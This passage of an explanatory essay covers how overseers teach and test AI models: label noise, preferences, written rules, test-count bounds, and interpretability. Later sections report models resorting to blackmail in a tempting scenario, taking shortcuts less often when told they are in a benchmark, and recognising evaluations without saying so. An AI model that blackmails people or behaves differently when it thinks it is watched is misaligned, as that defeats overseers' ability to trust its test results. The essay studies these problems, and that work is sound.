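*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) describes another experiment, in which 32 people taught a cut-off for lines instead of objects, and 56% of them started at the boundary. Zhu attributes this to the fact that lines differ in one respect, while objects differ in many. A squirrel is small enough to pick up, but it is also brown, shy and fond of nuts, and a learner might think one of these other features matters.

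In Zhu's model, every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the true cut-off is at 0.5 on one of them. The learner picks at random among all the single-feature cut-offs that fit its examples. The teacher gives one example on each side of the true cut-off and ignores the other features. If both examples are right next to the cut-off, they differ mostly on irrelevant features, so nearly all the remaining rules are about those, and the learner is wrong half the time. The best positions are *a* and 1 − *a*, where

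*a* = (1 − *c* + √(*c*² + 2*c*)) / 2

and *c* is the sum of the differences between the two examples on the irrelevant features. With no irrelevant features, *c* is 0 and the teacher should start at the boundary. Two random examples differ by a third on average on each feature, so with three irrelevant features *c* is about 1. The best pair is then at 0.87 and 0.13, which reduces the error to 37%. With 12 irrelevant features, the best pair is at 0.95 and 0.05.

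So starting with clear cases makes sense when the overseer can't control the examples' other features. When the overseer can control them, two examples at the boundary are enough if they are otherwise identical. The overseer of a language model can get close to this by writing pairs of requests that differ only in the detail that should change the answer.

### Instructions for teachers

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested whether people teach better with instructions. They recruited 160 people online to teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry face with a certain brow and mouth. Faces had 8 or 16 features, and a face belonged to the type if it met all of the rule's two to eight conditions on those features. The software highlighted the features that mattered and supplied the correct labels, so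 people could make mistakes only in choosing examples.

Of the 80 participants who got no advice, 17 eventually pinned down the rule, only one of them with the smallest possible set. The other 80 got step-by-step instructions for building the smallest set, which works like the earlier teaching set for a conjunction. Of these, 41 pinned down the rule, 17 of them with the smallest set. But 57 of the 80 said they had no trouble following the steps, so at least 40 of them made mistakes without noticing.

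Cakmak and Thomaz also tried looser advice, to vary the angry faces as much as possible and make the other faces almost angry. This helped less than the exact steps. For language models, *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly recommends adding edge cases and varying details that shouldn't matter. The paper has no experiments to support this, and an overseer who follows the advice still has to guess which irrelevant details the model might pick up on.

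According to research summarised in *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), a learner can learn more from well-chosen examples if it knows that someone chose them to teach. The earlier learner that concluded "never" from a single "don't" label worked this way.

An overseer could also ask a language model to choose the examples. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave models a task from research on human teachers. A pupil moves through a network of points and collects rewards, but doesn't know all the connections. The teacher sees the pupil's route and reveals one connection. Most of the models did about as well as the better human teachers. The models' choices best fitted a calculation that uses the route to infer which connections the pupil doesn't know, whereas some people revealed connections to large rewards.

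People taught better after marking three connections the pupil might not know, but the same exercise didn't reliably help the language models. All the teachers knew that the pupil always takes the best route it knows, so this task doesn't test whether a language model can choose examples for a learner with an unknown bias.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can do a lot of damage in the classical theory, because the learner permanently discards any rule that a label contradicts. If each label independently has a 25% chance of being wrong, the two labels that teach a cut-off are both right only 56% of the time.

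The obvious remedy is to ask several people and go with the majority. With an odd number *n* of labels, the majority is wrong with probability

the sum over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* of (*n* choose *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(*n* − *k*).

This is 15.6% for three labels, 4.9% for nine and 0.9% for 19. With 19 labels for each of the two examples (38 in total), the overseer has a 98% chance of teaching the right cut-off.

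Prohibitions need many more labels. To teach "never" to a learner with no preference in the single-exception class, the overseer needs a correct label for every one of the 1,000 requests. If she takes the majority of 19 labels per request, she should still expect about nine majorities to be wrong. For a 95% chance that every majority is right, she needs 53 labels per request, or 53,000 in total.

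A learner that groups inputs can do some of this averaging itself. If it treats all requests from couriers alike and uses the most common label, one label for each of 19 different courier requests works as well as 19 labels for a single request.

Having more people label each example doesn't fix mistakes they share. If everyone misjudges the same 5% of requests, the majority's error never falls below 5%. If 60% of people misjudge a certain kind of request, perhaps because a dangerous answer looks harmless, one label is wrong 60% of the time and a majority vote of 19 people is wrong 81% of the time. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that models trained on a weaker model's labels also inherit the weaker model's systematic mistakes, unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

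### How often people agree

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law than about the arts. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 pairs. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people each chose one of four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

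If one answer in every pair really is better, and people err independently at a rate *e*, then two of them agree with probability

1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*).

If experts make mistakes independently, agreement of 71.4% implies that each is wrong about 17% of the time, so the overseer would need 11 labels per pair to bring the majority's error below 1%. But experts who make the same mistake also agree, so the true error could be higher. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs. They may have been more accurate than people, or they may just have had the same biases.

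Some examples may have no single correct label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether people have a stable preference about every pair and whether the labelling task captures it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that disagreements between mental health experts reflected different clinical philosophies, so averaging can't resolve them.

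A majority vote can produce a rule that nobody holds. Suppose three experts each refuse any request that has a particular warning sign, and each expert looks for a different sign. The majority then refuses only requests that have at least two of the three signs.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

If good labels are expensive, an overseer can buy more labels of lower quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and yes/no questions about texts, science and everyday situations. They priced good labels at $1 and weak labels, which came from a much smaller model, at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama on the weak labels first, then on the good ones. The table shows the best result for each of several budgets.

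| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

An overseer should buy only weak labels if the budget is small and only good ones if it is large. For budgets in between, a mixture works best, because the model learns the task roughly from the weak labels and corrects its mistakes using the good ones.

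Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the questions where the model's predictions were least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget but didn't help at the other budgets. Putting two worked examples in every prompt helped more, adding five percentage points with a $65 budget.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 256 good labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in the Llama model with 8 billion weights, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the version with 70 billion. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten labels. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. A few labels should work less well if the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or if it has learned to predict what a fallible labeller would say.

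Later work on preferences also combines cheap and expensive labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled most of the pairs, and people labelled a selected 6% of pairs in one dataset and 7% in another. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% in the first and from 78.8% to 88.0% in the second. Like Google's method for labelling advertisements, the method depends on finding the pairs where a human label is most useful.

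Sometimes experts can say only that an answer is wrong. A heart specialist might be able to rule out one of four diagnoses without knowing which of the others is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels, assuming that experts are equally likely to exclude any of the wrong options. If there are *K* options and the model's accuracy is *A*, its estimator needs

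(*K* − 2 + *A*) / *A*

times as many of these labels as ordinary ones for the same precision. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this is 3.5 times as many with four options and 11 times as many with ten.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and ties

So far the overseer has mostly labelled inputs, but she can also tell a learner which answers are better than others. Suppose the learner scores answers by a weighted sum of 20 features, such as accuracy, politeness and length. The table shows what the learner can infer about the weights from different kinds of feedback.

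| What the overseer does | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|
| Picks the better of two answers | One inequality |
| Ranks four answers | Six inequalities, three of which imply the rest |
| Demonstrates the best of ten options | Nine inequalities |
| Judges two answers equally good | One equation |

Comparisons are quick to make, but each gives at most one bit of information. Comparisons alone also can't teach a learner how good an answer has to be before it should give one, however many the overseer makes, because adding ten points to every answer's score would leave every comparison the same. For example, when both answers are dangerous, the overseer still marks one as better.

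Writing an ideal answer takes longer than choosing between two answers, but it shows the learner that this answer beats all the alternatives. How much such a demonstration rules out depends on the situation. Suppose a self-driving car has to learn from a driver's demonstrations how many points of speed one point of safety is worth. If the driver gives up two points of speed for one of safety, the answer is at least two. If the driver won't give up three, it is at most three. If the car has already learned that speed and safety are both good, a hundred demonstrations in which the chosen option is both faster and safer add nothing.

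Finding the smallest useful set of demonstrations is a covering problem, like finding the smallest teaching set. Brown and Niekum proposed SCOT for this in 2019. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) uses SCOT as a baseline and describes it as computing the whole set before training starts. The teacher has to know the intended weights and how the learner interprets demonstrations.

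People don't always demonstrate what they want, so it matters how the learner interprets their demonstrations. *Alignment via Generalization* gives the example of drivers who roll slowly past a stop sign when the law requires a full stop. A learner that treats every demonstration as the best option will learn to roll past too.

Ties can be more informative than either. In 2026, researchers proposed deliberately adding ties to preference data. Suppose the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one. The learner can then fit the data by preferring quality, length or any mixture of the two. If the overseer adds two equally good answers of different lengths and labels them a tie, only a learner that gives length no weight fits the data.

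With 20 features, 19 independent ties leave a single line of possible weights, and one strict comparison shows which direction along it is correct. Twenty judgements therefore determine the weights except for their overall scale, which doesn't affect the choice of answer. No finite number of strict comparisons can do this, because inequalities always leave a range of possible weights.

The overseer can use a tie in ordinary preference training by including the pair twice, with a different winner each time. Suppose the learner gives the longer answer an 88% chance of winning. The label favouring the longer answer pushes the difference between the two answers' scores up with a force of 0.12, while the label favouring the shorter one pushes it down with a force of 0.88, so the difference shrinks to zero.

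The overseer doesn't need to know which irrelevant features the learner has picked up on, as long as the answers she marks as tied differ on them. This helps when the rival rules are hard to list. But she has to recognise when two answers are equally good, and if she slightly prefers long answers, the learner will pick up that preference from her ties. The count of 20 also applies only to a learner that adds up fixed features. A neural network can learn new features or treat the tied pairs as special cases.

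### Questions about rival rules

The overseer can have the learner select the inputs she labels, using those on which its candidate rules disagree. With 1,024 candidates, she needs up to 1,023 labels if each one eliminates a single rule, but only ten if each one halves the number left. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, collecting 19 labels for each of the ten inputs, or 190 in total, gives a 91% chance that all ten majorities are right.

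A neural network normally learns only one rule. In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a way to produce several, called "diversify and disambiguate". It trains several versions of a network's final part so that they all fit the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled ones. The overseer then labels a few inputs where they disagree. With the earlier film and restaurant reviews, for example, one version might learn sentiment and another topic.

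This relies on the learner's bias to supply the candidates. The overseer can't select the intended rule if training never finds it, and won't be asked about a dangerous rival that training misses. The unlabelled inputs also have to include cases where the rules disagree. As before, asking questions saves no labels when the candidates are "never" and the 1,000 rules that each make a single exception to it.

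### Written rules and reasons

An overseer can state a rule in six words, such as "never give out a customer's address", that can take 1,000 labels to teach. This works only if the learner reads the sentence as the overseer intended. This one leaves unclear, for example, whether customers can ask for their own address.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure the value of a description by the number of examples that would help the learner as much. In their model, the learner has to find *d* hidden weights. Each example is a random input with a slightly noisy output, and a description states every weight with a typical error of *τ*. If the description is certainly about the right task and the learner knows little else, it is worth about

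1/*τ*² + *d* + 1

examples. With five weights and a typical error of 0.1, this comes to 106.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the description is outdated or meant for another task. The description is then worth only 4.7 examples to a learner that hasn't seen any, and making it more precise hardly helps. If *p* is the chance that the description applies, an ideal learner scales the description's advice down by a factor of *p*, which leaves at least a fraction 1 − *p*² of the original error. About *p*²*d* examples would reduce the error by as much, where *d* is the number of weights. So for *p* = 0.9 and a learner that knows very little, the description is worth at most about 4 examples with five weights and 16 with 20.

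When the learner is unsure whether a description applies, examples restore the description's value by showing whether it does. After 100 examples, such a description is worth another 83.5 examples. A description that gives only three of the task's five weights also becomes more valuable, rising from 3.2 examples at first to 44 after the learner has seen 100. Examples can therefore make a description more useful, as well as substitute for one.

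Real learners don't always make ideal use of descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks where the description applied 90% of the time. The networks still discounted descriptions when all of them applied, and got only 60% of the possible benefit. Pretrained language models made too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, but most came close to the ideal if they could reason first. So the value of a written rule also depends on the learner's bias about how far to trust descriptions.

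These learners could see the description when they answered. Overseers can also use written rules during training, so that the model follows them without a reminder. Anthropic's overall impression is that training on the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on demonstrations alone, and that using both works best.

The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports figures from an Anthropic experiment that tested how often a model resorted to blackmail in a situation designed to tempt it. Training on examples of correct behaviour reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. The researchers then added reasoning about the model's values to the same responses, without changing the prompts or the final actions, and the rate fell to 3%. The reasons probably helped by ruling out narrow explanations of the behaviour, such as a rule that applies only to this kind of situation. But the model could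 in principle have learned to write good reasons without acting on them elsewhere.

In the *Model Spec Midtraining* experiments, documents about intended values made models follow those values significantly better, including in situations that training hadn't covered, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained a model on documents about a written charter, then fine-tuned it on examples that left out some of the charter's clauses. The model followed those clauses inconsistently, and did even worse when the researchers replaced the documents demonstrating them with the same amount of text describing them. Some of the apparent benefit of written rules may therefore come from the examples that accompany them. This matters most when an overseer can't demonstrate the behaviour and has to rely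 on a description alone.

### Learning from a collection of requirements

An overseer who can't write down everything she wants in one rule may still be able to list many separate requirements. *Alignment via Generalization* formalises this idea as Aligned-PAC, named after the "probably approximately correct" learning described earlier. Each requirement consists of a loss function that measures mistakes, a distribution of inputs and a maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much like a person on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations.

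The learner sees some of the requirements, and the aim is to minimise the probability of failing a new one drawn from the same distribution. Doing better than necessary on one requirement can't make up for failing another. This helps with rare but serious mistakes, because a model that never refuses will fail a requirement that consists entirely of dangerous requests, however rare they are in ordinary use.

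The theory gives clear numbers for checking a model that has already finished training. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the model fails more than a share *ε* of requirements by a margin of more than *γ*, where losses run from 0 to 1. She draws

2 ln(1/*δ*) / *ε* new requirements, with ln 2 / (2*γ*²) inputs for each,

rounding both numbers up, and accepts the model only if it passes them all. A model that is worse than she allows then has at most a probability *δ* of passing. With *ε* and *δ* at 5% and *γ* at 0.1, she needs 120 requirements and 35 inputs for each, or 4,200 inputs in total.

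How many requirements the model has to see during training is still an open question. A standard argument gives an answer for a learner that chooses from a finite list of *M* rules and can measure exactly whether each rule meets a requirement. If it finds a rule that meets all the training requirements, then

(ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

of them are enough. For 2^100 rules and the same 5% figures, that is 1,447 requirements. The number grows in proportion to ln *M*, so for a large neural network it would be far too high to be useful. A better bound would have to take into account which rules the network prefers.

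*Alignment via Generalization* also gives a procedure for meeting all the training requirements. It repeatedly trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model fails, and then combines the models by picking one at random for each use. The procedure works if some rule meets every requirement by a margin and ordinary training can always find a good enough model. For 100 requirements and an average improvement of 0.2 over the acceptable losses in every round, the theorem guarantees this with 95% confidence after about 6,100 rounds, each of which trains a new model.

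All these guarantees depend on the distribution the requirements come from. Somebody has to write the requirements or build a system that generates them, and a thousand slight variations on one requirement may cover little more than the original. If the overseer never thinks to include requests in Welsh, neither the training requirements nor the 120 new ones will test how the model handles Welsh.

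## How many tests confirm that the intended rule was learned?

An overseer can check whether a trained model learned the rule she intended by giving it inputs and judging its answers. In the single-exception class, a learner that prefers few exceptions learns "never give out the address" without any examples. But if the overseer sees only the learner's answers and can't assume it has this preference, she needs all 1,000 tests to confirm the rule.

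A set of tests confirms that the learner has learned the intended rule if every other rule in the class would get at least one test wrong. A set of examples must meet the same condition to teach the rule to a learner with no preference among rules. The number of tests needed is therefore the classical number of examples, whatever the learner's preferences. The table shows this for some of the earlier learners, assuming that the overseer knows the rule class but not the learner's preferences.

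| Learner and intended rule | Examples to teach it | Tests to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers few exceptions; "never", with 1,000 requests | 0 | 1,000 |
| Prefers more conditions; three conditions on 20 features | 2 | 5 |
| SVM; "at least three of five warning signs" | 2 | 20 |
| SVM; "never refuse", with 20 features | 1 | 1,048,576 |

A favourable bias in the learner always reduces the number of examples needed to teach the rule, but it reduces the number of tests needed to confirm the rule only if the overseer has independent grounds to believe the learner has that bias. For example, if she knows that the learner is an SVM and has its training examples, she can calculate its rule and needs no tests.

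Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the model learned "never" and a 50% chance that it learned one of the 1,000 exceptions, all equally likely. After the model has refused *n* different requests, the chance of an exception is

(1,000 − *n*) / (2,000 − *n*).

Her estimate of the probability that "never" is wrong is still 33% after 500 tests and doesn't fall below 1% until 990. If experience with similar learners had convinced her beforehand that "never" was 99% likely, she would have started at 1%.

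### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked when a short test can confirm that a robot shares a person's values, much as a driving test is meant to show that someone can drive. They call this machine testing rather than machine teaching because the robot answers the tester's questions.

Their robot scores each state of its environment with a weighted sum of *k* features and always acts optimally under its own weights. The tester uses the same features and knows her own weights. The robot is aligned if its behaviour is also optimal under her weights, whatever state it starts from.

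Under these assumptions, a few answers are enough to predict all the others, because they reveal the weights, which determine what the robot does everywhere. If the tester can ask how much the robot values a state, they can find the weights with *k* well-chosen questions, as with the earlier linear learner that returned its exact scores, no matter how many states there are.

She can also ask which of two courses of action the robot prefers. Write *w′* for the robot's weights and Φ(*a*) for the total of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action *a* and then behaves as she wants. The robot is aligned if

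*w′*·(Φ(*a*) − Φ(*b*)) > 0

in every state, for every action *a* that is best by her weights and every action *b* that isn't. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test needs to cover only the rest. The inequality has to be strict. A robot whose weights are all zero considers every action equally good, so the right behaviour is among its best options, but so is any other.

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses one point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to test any robot of this kind: whether it prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and whether it prefers land to water.

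They also tried a driving simulator, where the tester could only say which of two drives she preferred. They collected 100 such preferences from a simulated tester and removed the redundant ones. One of the resulting tests had six questions and classified every robot correctly, but the tester had to answer all 100 questions to find those six. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was right 72% of the time.

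A tester who can build her own environments, and see everything the robot would do in them, needs only two test environments. These confirm that the robot is aligned, to within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and intended values, even if the available actions and their effects differ. Two is a little misleading as a count of examples, because she sees one decision per state in each environment, so with 1,000 states she would see 2,000 decisions.

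This is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has a short list of features that determines its behaviour. An exception for request 612 would need its own feature, and if every request had its own feature, *k* would be 1,000 again. Testing the model by asking about its preferences also works only if its answers match what it would do.

Brown and colleagues also show that, without these assumptions, no finite number of tests can prove that a robot is aligned if the tester sees only its actions and the robot may choose them partly at random. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that gives out the address in one of every 100 replies to request 612 will pass a single test on that request 99% of the time.

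### Three divided by the number of tests

Since proof is usually out of reach, overseers try to show that failures are rare. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is 5% or less when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It takes about 3,000 tests to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. Even then, an assistant that answers ten million requests a day could fail almost ten times a day.

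Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the failure rate. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/*n*, so the overseer needs about 50% more tests than for 95%.

A single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so she would need about 4,700 tests to show a rate below one in a thousand. If she retrains the model to fix the failure, she should draw new tests, because the retraining may have changed other answers and the model may have memorised the old tests.

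The overseer also has to notice the failures. If she overlooks 20% of them at random, she needs 3,750 tests instead of 3,000. If she always overlooks a certain kind of failure, such as dangerous answers that look harmless, running more tests won't help her find it.

If a model answers partly at random, she can apply the same bound to each request separately. If she tests each of the 1,000 requests 299 times, for a total of 299,000 tests, a model that gives out the address at least 1% of the time on even one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing.

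The bound can also provide evidence about a learner's bias. An overseer could train 300 small models, each on a different prohibition with few enough possible inputs that she can test every input. If every model learns its prohibition exactly, she can be 95% confident that the training procedure fails on fewer than 1% of prohibitions like these. She then has to judge whether the prohibition she cares about is like them.

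### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose that requests in Welsh make up 0.01% of the inputs the overseer samples from, and that the model gets all of them wrong. It has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If the developer then launches the product in Wales and their share rises to 10%, the model fails on one request in ten.

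If no input becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can grow at most *k*-fold, so the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. But the overseer often can't put a limit on *k*. György and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know how future inputs will be distributed. Developers test on a growing set of benchmarks, add training data wherever a model does badly, and repeat. György and colleagues see this cycle as a sign that developers want correct answers on all inputs.

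Some users also look for failures on purpose. If each rewording of a forbidden request independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, someone who tries 1,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Rare but serious failures need separate tests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A random sample of 3,000 requests contains about three dangerous ones, and a model that refuses all three could still be answering up to 63% of dangerous requests, at 95% confidence. If the overseer instead tests 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, she can conclude, at the same confidence, that it answers fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Dangerous requests that the model answers would then make up fewer than one in a million of all requests, and it would take 3 million randomly sampled requests to show the same thing. This conclusion holds only if the dangerous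 requests she writes resemble those real users send.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *r*. If it mistakes a share *q* of the tests for real use, the overseer sees failures at a rate of only *qr*, so passing *n* tests shows that

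*r* < 3 / (*qn*).

If the model mistakes one test in ten for real use, 3,000 tests show only that *r* is below 1% rather than 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the tests show nothing about real use.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models questions about where each came from. They combined the answers into a score for how much a transcript looked like a test. Across the models, a test outscored a real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested from each company did best, and all three have released newer ones since.

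These figures show how well the models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act on what they conclude. The figures would also be too low if any of the models hid this ability. Li and colleagues conclude that results from an easily recognisable test are valid only if the model behaves the same way in real use.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut 34% of the time in a task designed to tempt models into taking it. Adding a line that identified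 the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it can tell that its actions have no consequences. So the overseer can't correct for this recognition by always adjusting her results in the same direction.

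Overseers can try to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the new model write another, so that the model responds to something a real user said. However, Li and colleagues found that a conversation's resemblance to a test still depended on which model had written the original answers, even after they replaced up to nine of the final messages. A sample of real conversations will also contain few of the rare, dangerous requests that matter most.

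*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment. The model appeared to recognise the evaluation, so the evaluator concluded that the tests weren't informative enough.

### Evidence from inside the model

In Brown and colleagues' setting, a tester who can read the robot's weights needs no other evidence. Nobody can read a language model's rule from its weights, but researchers can learn something from its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could use activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

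Researchers can also change the model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern of activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the effect of being tested, so 8% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in real use either.

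Other tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

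Anthropic has since used internal evidence to estimate how often recognising a test affects a model's choices. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked this recognition to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report gives little idea of how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test. Without knowing this, an overseer can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

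The strength of the evidence from a clean inspection depends on the tool's error rates. Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 80% of models with a hidden exception and for 10% of models without one. If it raises no alarm, the odds of an exception fall to 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of what they were. In the single-exception class, the odds would fall by the same factor if the overseer ran 778 of the 1,000 tests and the model passed them all. But the overseer can measure the tool's error rates only on models whose exceptions are already known, usually because somebody planted them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a deliberately misaligned model, and automated investigators did better with it than without it. Exceptions that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

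Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their answers and written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. However, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. For now, an overseer has no dependable way to tell how many tests can be replaced by an inspection that finds no problems.
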